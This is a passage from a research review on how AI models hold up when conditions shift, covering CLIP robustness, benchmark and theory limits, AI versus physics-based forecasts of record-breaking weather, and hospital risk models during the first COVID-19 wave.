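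Researchers disagreed about whether varied images or captions made OpenAI's CLIP more robust, as *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) describes. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested this directly by comparing CLIP-type models trained on ImageNet pictures with captions to ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures without them. Both kinds followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP, so the captions alone did not produce the robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* supports this conclusion, since the later CLIP-type models trained on large web collections were robust and those trained on captioned ImageNet pictures were not.

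*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally did no better than standard models outside the natural variations. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets of sketches or cartoons were meant to be in a style absent from the training data, but web-scale collections cover so many styles that they may already contain the test conditions. If so, part of CLIP's robustness to natural variations comes from having trained on similar conditions.

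A model that has learned from sketches is better at sketches, which is still a real benefit to users. That benefit should carry over to emergencies that have happened often and left plenty of pictures or text, such as flooded streets, but it gives much less reason for confidence about an event with no precedent. The old tests are also hard to use on current models, because the photographs have been online for years and may be in the training data. Barbu and colleagues expected this and put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet image so that others could recognise leaked copies.

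The evidence on text models is broadly similar. The CLIP paper cites an earlier study of question answering that found little effective robustness, and leaves open whether zero-shot language models such as the GPT family would do better. The section on general reasoning models covers how such models handle events later than their training data.

### Where the line bends or reverses

Miller and colleagues found their clearest exception in medical images. In the tumour task, models that scored 95% at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at a new one. Guessing would score 50%, since each image either contains a tumour or doesn't. The scatter remained after averaging each model over ten training runs, so choosing the model with the best score at the familiar hospitals would have been almost a random choice. The hospitals differed mostly in how they stained and scanned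 the tissue, which is routine variation rather than an emergency.

Models with higher ordinary accuracy can also do worse after conditions change. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes a way to produce this reversal with handwritten digits. The team coloured the digits so that colour gave a slight hint of the right answer, and mislabelled some of the training examples. They then tested the models on correctly labelled digits for which colour was a weaker hint. Models with higher ordinary accuracy did better on this test when few training labels were wrong, but worse when many were. The reversal also occurred with satellite images, but not when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels exactly. Mislabelled records are common enough in practice for this to matter outside experiments.

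Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so the model could use the tube as a shortcut. A model that gets better at finding the tube will be more accurate on data like the training data, but it will miss more of the patients who have not been diagnosed yet.

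Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks lack shortcuts that work in training but fail when conditions change. If every shortcut keeps working, whatever raises accuracy before the change will also raise it afterwards, which produces the strong positive correlation known as "accuracy on the line". They derive the conditions under which a benchmark can reveal reliance on shortcuts, and show that the correlation disappears when those conditions hold. They examined widely used benchmarks, including some of the WILDS tasks, and most still showed the correlation. On their account, results on these benchmarks are poor evidence that shortcuts are harmless.

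*NICO++* (2023) introduced a new image collection and compared it with several others on covariate shift (change in the inputs) and concept shift (change in how inputs relate to labels). It presented its own collection as superior because it had the most covariate shift and the least concept shift. That choice is sensible for clean comparisons between training methods, but it also steers the field away from concept shift, the kind of change most likely to break a model in a crisis.

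*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies meaningful groups of examples within standard test sets for which the line does not hold, even though it holds for the set as a whole. The paper disputes the argument that harmful shortcuts may be rare in practice, which defenders of the line can support by noting that the WILDS changes came from real hospitals and satellites. Because the method searches for such groups, it shows that they exist but gives less evidence of how often a user would encounter one. In a crisis, however, a single kind of case can suddenly make up most of the workload, and if it belongs to one of those groups, the overall line won't reliably predict the system's accuracy.

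### What theory guarantees

A mathematical limit on the loss would be more useful than a pattern that may or may not hold. The simplest kind, which Miller and colleagues quote, states that a model's accuracy under two distributions cannot differ by more than some measure of the distance between them. The best-known version for classifiers comes from Shai Ben-David and colleagues. In its standard form, for tasks with two possible answers, it reads

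ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The term ε_S(h) is the error rate of model h in familiar conditions S, and ε_T(h) is its error rate in new conditions T. The distance ½ d(S, T) ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on the set of models under consideration. It is the largest difference, across all pairs of models in the set, between how often the two models disagree in S and how often they disagree in T. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates in S and T that any single model in the set could achieve.

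Researchers can estimate the distance without knowing the correct answers, because it depends only on how models respond to inputs. But the distance is least informative when conditions are most unusual. Suppose two models agree on every day in the record and disagree on every day above 48 °C. In a heatwave made up entirely of days above 48 °C, the distance is 1, so the formula guarantees only that the error rate is at most 100%.

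When the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, λ can be large even if the inputs stay the same. Suppose a lender's applicants look exactly as they did last year, so the distance is 0, but a recession has reversed the outcome for 40% of them. People who would have repaid now default, and vice versa. Any model is wrong about each of those applicants in one year or the other, so its two error rates add up to at least 40%, and λ is at least 0.40. Under the formula, a model with a 1% error rate last year could be wrong about 41% of applicants this year. The lender can't calculate λ until it learns who repaid. Leaving λ out means assuming that some model would do well in both years, which is false in this example.

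Even where λ is small, the limit is loose. Miller and colleagues point out that it gives a precise prediction only when accuracy barely changes, but their plots showed losses that were both large and highly predictable. The theory therefore doesn't explain the line, and nothing guarantees that the line will hold.

### From mild changes to crises

How drastic a change looks to a person is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model will lose. ImageNet models lost more than ten points on slightly less typical photographs, while some of the real changes that Koh and colleagues examined caused almost no loss. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that AI weather models still outperformed a physics-based one on most forecasts of record heat. Scaling up the loss from a change of hospital would therefore be a poor way to estimate the loss in a pandemic, because the estimate could be too high or too low.

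Nearly all of these experiments tested covariate shift, because the correct answers stayed the same when conditions changed. A tumour, for example, is still a tumour at another hospital. The results are most relevant to crises in which familiar things look unfamiliar, such as a street filled with smoke. They are much less informative about concept shift, which affected some hospital and power-demand models in 2020.

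Drawing the line also requires data that isn't available in time during a crisis. Researchers drew it by scoring dozens or hundreds of models on thousands of labelled examples from the new conditions. In an emergency, a hospital has one or two models, patients whose outcomes may not be known for weeks, and cases too alike to count as independent. It could use a line from the last epidemic to choose a model for the next, which is probably better than relying on ordinary accuracy alone when the two epidemics are similar. The tumour results suggest how large the error could be if they aren't.

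Recht and colleagues found that people did equally well on new and old images, but the task was naming animals and vehicles on a screen. In a crisis, the alternative to the AI might be a doctor in the sixteenth hour of a shift on an overfull ward, and none of these experiments measured how well people perform in those conditions.

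## Weather forecasts beyond the historical record

Weather provides the best available test of how AI systems perform beyond the historical record, because weather records are broken often enough for researchers to compare AI with physics-based simulation on thousands of cases. The results from 2026 seem to contradict each other. An April study found that a physics-based model forecast record-breaking weather better than AI models did, but two October studies found that AI was better on record heat. The studies compared different kinds of forecast and scored them differently, which explains much of the disagreement but not all.

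### How the two kinds of model work

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the equations of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how conditions in each cell change over the next few minutes. It repeats this until it reaches the day of the forecast. It uses approximate formulas for clouds and other features smaller than a grid cell, and these cause some of its errors. The model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, called the analysis, which combines new observations with an earlier short forecast.

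The leading physics-based model belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation. The studies use two forms of it. HRES is a single high-resolution run that gives a deterministic forecast, with one value for each place and time. The ensemble forecast consists of 50 runs that start from slightly different conditions. If the temperature exceeds 40 °C in 10 of the 50 runs, the forecast probability of that happening is 20%.

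Most AI weather models are neural networks that learn from past data to predict the weather a few hours ahead, without using equations of motion. To forecast several days ahead, the network repeatedly takes its own output as its next input. Developers usually train on data from 1979 onwards in ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather. A trained model can produce a forecast in minutes on one graphics processor, while a physics-based model needs a supercomputer. But AI models still depend on physics-based models, which are used to produce ERA5 and most of the estimates of current weather that AI forecasts start from.

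AI models have overtaken physics-based ones on average scores. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's GraphCast model outperformed the physics-based HRES model on 90% of 1,380 measures, and that Google's ensemble model, GenCast, outperformed the ECMWF ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320. These scores average over the globe and every day of the test period, so record-breaking weather barely affects them.

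The equations of motion still hold in weather beyond the historical record, but the relationships an AI model has learned from a few decades of data may not. Messori and colleagues describe an early experiment in which a neural network reproduced a simple chaotic system almost perfectly when its training data covered all of the system's behavior, but did very poorly on any part the researchers had removed. Physics-based models also have weaknesses in extremes, because approximations that work on most days can be less accurate in unusual conditions.

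### AI models on the records of 2018 and 2020

The April study, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), was the first systematic global test. The team defined records by calendar month and land cell (about 25 km wide), much as Van Velthoven's team later did, but took the previous heat, cold and wind records from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017. In 2020 alone, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can set records in many neighbouring cells.

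The study compared HRES with three deterministic AI models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Over all cases in 2020, the AI models generally had smaller errors than HRES, except that Pangu-Weather did not beat it on temperature. In record-breaking cases, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it applies to). The gap was widest for forecasts a day or two ahead.

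The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather exceeded the old record, as if the forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES's error on cold records hardly changed with the margin, and it underestimated heat and wind records only mildly. The AI models also tended to make errors on the same events, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may result from the models' common training data. This overlap supports the claim that separately built systems make errors in the same cases, at least for models that learn from the same archive.

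Zhang and colleagues concluded that current AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. They expected ensemble AI models to have the same problem because these models learn from the same historical data. They advised weather services to keep running physics-based models alongside AI, and suggested adding simulated extremes to the training data.

### Removing the strongest storms from training

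Comparing HRES and GraphCast on past records cannot isolate the effect of the training data, because the two models differ in almost everything else. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues changed only the training data. A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the historical record contains no example.

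Sun and colleagues trained five versions of an AI model called FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data. Another left out every sample that contained a tropical cyclone of Category 3, 4 or 5 anywhere in the world, and the others left out such storms only in particular regions. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The version trained without strong storms anywhere had to forecast cyclones with sustained winds of at least 252 km/h, although its training data included none above Category 2, which ends at 177 km/h.

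Sun and colleagues found that an AI weather model trained without strong storms could not forecast them accurately. Versions trained without strong storms from just one region were more promising, since they could apply some of what they had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

The FourCastNet experiment is the strongest evidence that AI weather models need examples of extremes. The version trained on all the data serves as a control, because any difficulty in forecasting or scoring the 20 storms affects both versions. But the test is deliberately harsh, because the other version's training data left out Category 3 and 4 storms as well as Category 5 ones. FourCastNet is also an early model that gives a single forecast, so the result may not carry over fully to newer ensemble models.

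A real storm in the United Arab Emirates on 16 April 2024 further tested whether AI models can learn from other regions. One place recorded 259.5 mm of rain in 24 hours, reportedly a national record, and Dubai Airport received 144 mm, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. The rainfall was roughly twice the regional maximum in the AI models' training data, yet GraphCast and ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead, as Messori and colleagues report from the study by Sun's group. That study, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, attributes the success to similar storms elsewhere in the training data and calls this transfer between regions translocation.

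A local record can therefore be ordinary weather for a model trained on the whole planet. The United Kingdom had never recorded 40 °C before July 2022, but ERA5 contains many hotter afternoons in the Sahara. Those examples help only if the air over London behaves enough like air elsewhere. When a cyclone is stronger than any in the training data for any ocean, the model has no comparable example to draw on, and Sun's experiment imitated this harder case. Most tests on records, including those by Zhang's team, mix local records with global ones.

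### The forecaster's dilemma

The October replies to Zhang's team begin with an explanation of what a deterministic AI model predicts. Training usually minimises the average squared error, so the best prediction is the mean of all the outcomes that might follow from today's weather. If tomorrow is equally likely to bring 36 °C or 42 °C, the best forecast by this measure is 39 °C, even though that temperature may be unlikely. The mean is usually milder than the extremes it averages over.

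A perfect forecast will look biased if researchers check it only on days that turned out to be extreme. Scoring forecasters only on extremes therefore rewards those who exaggerate, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose tomorrow's temperature departs from normal by A + B, where A and B are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and the same variance. A perfect forecaster can know A today, but nobody can know B. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is then A, because B averages zero.

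On days when the total turns out to be y, the average value of A is

E[A | A + B = y] = y × Var(A) / (Var(A) + Var(B)) = y / 2

So on days that turn out 4 degrees above normal, the ideal forecast averages 2 degrees above normal, a shortfall of 2 degrees. On days that turn out 6 degrees above normal, it averages 3, a shortfall of 3. These errors show the same steady growth that Zhang's team found, even though nothing limits how high the ideal forecast can go. Growing errors alone therefore don't show that a model cannot extrapolate.

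If a forecaster doubled every forecast, the forecasts would average exactly 4 on the days that reached 4, and would look unbiased. But the mean squared error over all days would double, and many people would receive warnings of heat that never came.

Zhang and colleagues took precautions against this dilemma. They reported errors over all days, compared false alarms with missed records, and ran a test on days when both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not a record followed. HRES still performed better in all the tests restricted to records.

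The dilemma also does not explain why HRES did better, because selecting extreme days penalises a single realistic simulation too. In the example, a simulation that knew A and replaced B with its own random draw would also average 2 on days that reached 4, with larger errors than the ideal forecast. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) say HRES did better because a single run is not pulled towards the mean. But they found that HRES was above the average of the physics ensemble in more than 80% of record cases, and a random draw from that ensemble would be above it only about half the time. HRES must have run warmer than the ensemble, contained extra information about those days, or benefited from the data used to check it.

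### Threshold-weighted scores and tail calibration

A fairer test scores the probability of a record in every day's forecast, whether or not a record fell. The simplest such measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecast that gave a record a 30% chance scores 0.49 if the record falls and 0.09 if it does not. The Brier score is a proper score, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

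The Brier score ignores how far the temperature went beyond the record. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers this by adding up the Brier score over every possible temperature. A threshold-weighted version adds up only the part above a threshold t that researchers fix in advance, such as the old record:

twCRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, y is the observed temperature, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y ≤ z and 0 otherwise.

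Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate this with a normally distributed forecast (mean 41 °C, standard deviation 1 °C) for a place whose record is 40 °C. If the temperature reaches 43 °C, the threshold-weighted score is about 1.45, because the forecast gave too little probability to such intense heat. If the temperature reaches only 38 °C, or any other value up to 40 °C, the score is about 0.60, a penalty for the false alarm. A forecaster who exaggerates receives this penalty on the many days when no record is broken.

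Forecasters also need the stated probabilities of extremes to be reliable, which is called tail calibration. It has two conditions. First, events above a high threshold, such as the previous record, must happen as often as forecast. If the probabilities of a record, added up over many places and days, come to 50, about 50 records should be broken. Second, when the temperature does pass the threshold, the forecast must have given the right probabilities for how far above it the temperature would go. A model that is well calibrated over all days can still be badly calibrated for extremes.

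### AI ensembles on the heat records of 2022

Wessel and colleagues used these measures to compare two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast), with ECMWF's physics ensemble. They compared forecasts of temperatures over land throughout 2022, up to five days ahead. They also included the physics ensemble with a standard statistical correction, which uses past errors at each place to shift the ensemble's average and adjust its spread. Weather services routinely make such corrections before issuing a forecast, so the corrected ensemble is closer to what AI would replace.

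| Ensemble | Heat records above every member | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records observed for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 39–45% | (baseline) | 1.48 |
| Physics, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | About 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | About 0.97 |

An ensemble gives no chance to a record that is higher than all of its members. In about four records out of ten, the raw physics ensemble would have given no warning even to an official who would open cooling centres on a 2% risk. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was above every member of that ensemble in forecasts issued 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to values close to what occurred.

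Physics ensembles are known to have too little spread in their forecasts of temperatures near the ground. This can be corrected, and the corrected ensemble missed as few records as the AI ensembles did, so this weakness explains much of the gap in that column. But the correction went too far, and the corrected ensemble forecast far more records than occurred. The AI ensembles were close to calibrated in the tail and had better Brier and threshold-weighted scores. Weather services also blend several models and let meteorologists adjust the result. Wessel and colleagues did not test that full process, so a comparison with the forecasts the public would receive is still missing.

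Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on a coarser grid, up to ten days ahead, and also covered cold and wind. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted scores for passing the old record were 18–34% better than the physics ensemble's for heat and 34–41% better for cold. Ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For heat, the advantage grew as the threshold moved further beyond the record. Two days ahead, it was 55–62% when the threshold was two standard deviations of the yearly maxima above the old record (a depth of 2).

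That last figure is less impressive than it looks. Only 28 combinations of place and time reached a depth of 2 in 2022, and some of them probably belong to the same heatwave. The physics ensemble forecast such deep records about eight times as often as they occurred, so most of the AI ensembles' gain came from fewer false alarms. Even when the threshold is the old record itself, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement two days ahead came from cases where no record was set.

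Avoiding false alarms helps keep people responding to warnings, but it is different from forecasting the disasters that do arrive. On the 28 deepest heat cases alone, WeatherNext 2's ordinary score was 18% worse than the physics ensemble's. The forecaster's dilemma makes that comparison unreliable too, because it favours an ensemble that forecasts too many records. The evidence for cold was clearer. On the 203 cases that reached a depth of 2, WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted error was about half the physics ensemble's (0.38 °C against 0.74 °C), so it was better on the extreme cold that occurred.

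### Disagreement over what the weather was

The two October studies appear to contradict each other about the physics ensemble. Wessel's team found that it forecast too few heat records, while Van Velthoven's team found that it forecast far too many deep ones. The main reason is probably that the teams checked the forecasts against different data. Van Velthoven's team mostly used ERA5, and Wessel's team mostly used HRES-fc0, the starting state of each HRES forecast. Both datasets estimate the actual weather by combining observations with a version of ECMWF's model, but HRES-fc0 uses a newer version with a finer grid.

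The estimates differ most on extremes. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 cases of record heat over land by Wessel's definition and HRES-fc0 contains 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appear in both. When Wessel's team checked the AI ensembles against ERA5, most of their advantage on records disappeared, and at some lead times the physics ensemble had the better Brier score. But an older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, beat the physics ensemble when checked against ERA5 and did worse than every other model when checked against HRES-fc0. AI models learn the quirks of their training data, including its errors, and score well when checked against the same data.

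The choice of reference data also affects the April result. Zhang's team checked most of the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against HRES-fc0, which is standard practice. In a similar comparison for 2020, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the choice of dataset reversed the temperature rankings. For heat records forecast two days ahead, GraphCast's typical error was 1.4 °C against either dataset, while HRES's was 2.3 °C against ERA5 and 0.9 °C against HRES-fc0. Zhang's team had partly addressed this objection by also testing operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against HRES-fc0, and HRES still performed better. If HRES-fc0 is the more accurate record of the weather, as Wessel's team believes, then HRES's lead over the deterministic AI models on temperature records was real.

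As a more independent check, Wessel and colleagues compared the 2022 forecasts with readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 had a 10% better Brier score than the physics ensemble for station records three days ahead, and 19% better twelve hours later, when it was daytime over most land. These results also favor the AI ensembles, but by a smaller margin than in the main test. However, 50–52% of station records were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because a grid cell averages over an area in which one station may be much hotter. Still, both kinds of ensemble gave no warning of about half the records or more to a town that depends on the raw forecast for its grid cell.

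### Wind, cyclones and rain

The case for AI is weaker for variables other than temperature. In Van Velthoven's tests, three of the four AI ensembles forecast wind records two days ahead 16–19% better than the physics ensemble. For winds at a depth of 2, ten days ahead, two of those three were about 5% worse. The fourth, a reduced version of GenCast, was already 29% worse at the old record two days ahead. In the rerun for 2020, HRES had smaller errors than the deterministic AI models on the wind records that occurred, whichever dataset was used to define the records or measure the errors. The forecaster's dilemma applies here too, and when HRES and an AI model both forecast a wind record, the AI model was closer to ERA5. Still, the evidence favoring physics-based models is more consistent for extreme wind than for heat.

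AI models can be better at forecasting a tropical cyclone's path than its strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones with hurricane-force winds. In 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, assigned higher probability than the physics ensemble to the actual positions of about 90% of storms. That figure covers 41 of the 53 storms, because the team excluded those that too few ensemble members reproduced. FGN also located the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately. But its probabilities were not well calibrated, and it underestimated peak winds, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference.

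A cyclone's track matters most for deciding which coast to evacuate, and its intensity for deciding whether people can shelter at home. Forecasters can already combine an AI track forecast with a physics-based intensity forecast by reading both. AI may be closing the gap in intensity. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as global weather data. Its developers report better intensity forecasts than HAFS, a specialised high-resolution physics model, and have run the system live since June 2025. An independent test on the strongest storms would make the claim more convincing.

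A model can also predict cyclone tracks well on average but fail on unusual storms. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. A forecast that averages the possible tracks works better for a storm on a steady course than for one that might turn either way.

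The evidence is least settled for rain, which Zhang's team left out because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases. *MAUSAM* (2025) compared AI forecasts of the Indian monsoon with local observations and found that the forecasts had too few days with more than 50 mm of rain and too many with light or moderate rain. During the Henan floods of July 2021, when rainfall broke China's one-hour record, GraphCast predicted the location of the rain better than HRES but underestimated the total by more, according to Messori and colleagues.

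AI models forecast the rainfall in Hong Kong's storms of 4 and 5 August 2025 better than ECMWF's physics-based model did. *A historical record of four black rainstorm episodes in Hong Kong, China* (2025) reports that both kinds of model captured the weather pattern as much as a week ahead. The AI models gave daily totals of the right order of magnitude, while ECMWF's model mostly forecast 50–70 mm near the city, far too little. The AI forecasts were persistent enough for the weather service to issue a special message to the public on the evening of 4 August. Individual storms like these show what can happen but give little evidence of how often it does, and the same study notes that neither kind of model can yet pick out a historic rainstorm a couple of weeks ahead.

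### Peer-reviewed studies and preprints

Messori and colleagues searched the literature at the end of October 2026 and found 73 peer-reviewed studies comparing AI and physics-based forecasts of extremes. They concluded that AI models mostly do better on temperature extremes and cyclone tracks, while physics-based models generally still do better on peak intensity and record-breaking events. Their search excluded preprints, including those by Wessel's, Van Velthoven's and Chalumeau's teams, and their main evidence on record-breaking events was the study by Zhang's team. They acknowledge that nearly all the peer-reviewed tests on such events used deterministic models.

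The review and the October preprints are therefore compatible. Deterministic AI models have performed poorly on unprecedented events in published studies, while new AI ensembles look better than the physics ensemble on heat and cold. The ensemble results still need peer review and more years of data, since both preprints on records cover only 2022. ECMWF has also increased the physics ensemble's resolution since then.

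Which forecast is better also depends on the decision. Closing a beach does little harm compared with a drowning, so an official should act even when the probability is low, and needs a model that rarely misses a dangerous day. Shutting down a port is expensive, so its managers need a model that rarely raises a false alarm. Messori and colleagues cite an analysis of temperature and wind forecasts in which HRES was more valuable when protection was cheap compared with the possible loss, and AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, was more valuable when protection was expensive. Many emergency measures are cheap compared with the losses they could prevent, which gives weather services a reason to keep HRES even when AIFS has the better average score.

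Combining AI and physics-based models has produced some of the largest and most consistent gains in the peer-reviewed studies. For the North China floods of July 2023, for example, researchers used Pangu-Weather's forecast of the large-scale weather to drive a detailed regional physics model. The regional model usefully forecast, up to 8.5 days ahead, where more than 400 mm of rain would fall, compared with 3 days when a global physics-based model supplied the large-scale weather.

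## When learned relationships stop holding: hospitals and power grids

People's habits can change overnight, unlike the physics of weather. When governments closed offices and shops in March 2020, the same temperature and day of the week no longer led to the electricity demand that forecasting models had learned to predict. Hospitals postponed routine operations and filled with COVID-19 patients, whose disease was absent from the models' training data. Power grids are a fairly clear case of concept shift, in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. In hospitals the mix of patients also changed, which is covariate shift, and most studies can't separate the two.

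Hospitals also get feedback more slowly than power grids. A grid operator knows the actual demand within hours of the period it forecast, while a hospital may wait weeks to learn whether a patient survived. This delay limits how quickly anyone can notice and fix a failing model.

### Sepsis alerts in the first wave

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals use, estimates the percentage chance that a patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the university's hospital alerts staff when the score reaches 6, and many other institutions use 5 or 6. Even if the scores are accurate, about 94% of patients who score 6 will not develop sepsis in that time, so alerting at these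 thresholds produces many false alarms.

Wong, Cao and colleagues counted sepsis model alerts in four US health systems from November 2019 to April 2020 and aligned the data by the week of each hospital's first Covid-19 case (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, 2021).

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
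| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Cancelled operations explain part of the rise in the last column, because patients who come in for routine surgery are healthier than most and rarely trigger an alert. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered one, their absence would have raised the figure to only 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The other 410 alerts a day came from sicker patients, a model that scored Covid patients badly, or both. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we can't tell which from their counts. More than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave moved to intensive care or died, so many of the extra alerts may have correctly flagged patients in danger.

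Even a correct sepsis alert could have been of little use. Many hospitals had designed their response to these alerts around bacterial infections, and antibiotics don't work against a virus, so the same score no longer implied the same treatment.

The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid patient arrived, because nurses reported a volume that "felt untenable", not because it had measured a loss of accuracy. The pause is fairly good evidence that safeguards weaken in a crisis, since alerts protect patients only if staff have time to respond, and the number of alerts rose when staff had the least time. It is much weaker evidence that the model's error rate rose.

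Nobody measured whether patients did better with the alerts or without them, or counted how many alerts the older alternative, a set of simple clinical rules, would have produced in the same weeks. Wong and colleagues note that no sepsis warning system had reliably improved patients' outcomes before the pandemic, so pausing the alerts may have done little harm.

### Predicting deaths after surgery

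Two studies from a university hospital in Munich measured accuracy. In *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023) used records of 107,468 patients who had surgery between June 2014 and March 2020. They trained a neural network and an XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees, to predict which patients would die in hospital from information available before the operation.

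The main score was the AUROC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk of death to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model. In April and May 2020, the XGBoost model's AUROC fell from 0.951 to 0.914 and the neural network's from 0.942 to 0.914. A stricter score, which depends on how many of the flagged patients actually die, fell by about half or more for both models.

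The XGBoost model's main error during the pandemic's first wave was raising more false alarms. At the team's chosen threshold, it flagged 10.6% of survivors, up from 7.3% before the pandemic. It caught 77% of deaths, up from 72%, though the 77% figure is based on only 22 deaths. Emergency cases had risen from 18.0% to 22.8% of the total, and the patients were older and sicker, so more of them resembled patients who die after surgery.

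In a follow-up, *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) trained 269 models on data up to the end of 2019. They tested them on patients from January to March 2020 and again on patients from April and May. The average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87. A plain linear model, close to the formulas that hospitals have used for decades, fell from 0.94 to 0.90, and the best complex models, which combined all the others, fell from 0.95 to 0.91. The complex models kept their small lead in AUROC but lost most of their lead on the stricter score, where they had 0.26 against the linear model's 0.19 before the pandemic and 0.09 against 0.08 during it.

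Kagerbauer and colleagues also tried three precautions. They gave older records less weight, trained on only the latest six months of data, or put all the numerical inputs on a common scale. None prevented the drop, which is unsurprising because all three used only data from before the pandemic.

Retraining on the new data may have made the models worse. Andonov and colleagues added first-wave patients to the training data and tested the retrained models on patients from June to September 2020, when hospital routines had partly returned to normal. The retrained XGBoost model scored 0.907, compared with 0.931 for the old one, and the retrained neural network scored 0.747, compared with 0.907. The team concluded that retraining too early can fit a model to conditions that are about to end.

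That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. First-wave patients made up only about 2% of the new training data, and the team also retuned every model's settings, so some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs. The neural network's score had a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.89. By the second wave, the old and retrained XGBoost models scored almost the same (0.944 and 0.942). The team's advice to run the old and new models side by side for a while doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

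Neither Munich study asked surgeons or anaesthetists to predict deaths in the same weeks, so the results don't show whether the models lost more accuracy than doctors did. Doctors also faced unfamiliar patients that spring.

### Two hospitals where the models held up

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, by Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), reports more reassuring results from two German hospitals, a community hospital and a specialised heart and diabetes centre. The team trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on earlier years and tested them on data up to 2021, covering about 370,000 cases in all. No model's AUROC changed significantly from year to year, and neither hospital had a surge of alerts during the pandemic.

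Calibration did shift for sepsis and delirium. A badly calibrated model may still rank patients correctly, but an alert threshold set at a 3% risk no longer corresponds to a 3% risk. To find out whether this mattered to doctors, the team calculated the net benefit of using each model, which in its standard form is

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p)

Here TP is the number of correct alerts, FP the number of false alerts, N the number of patients and p the risk at which the model raises an alert. Net benefit did not differ significantly between years at the thresholds doctors would use, so Cabanillas Silva and colleagues concluded that the models remained clinically useful.

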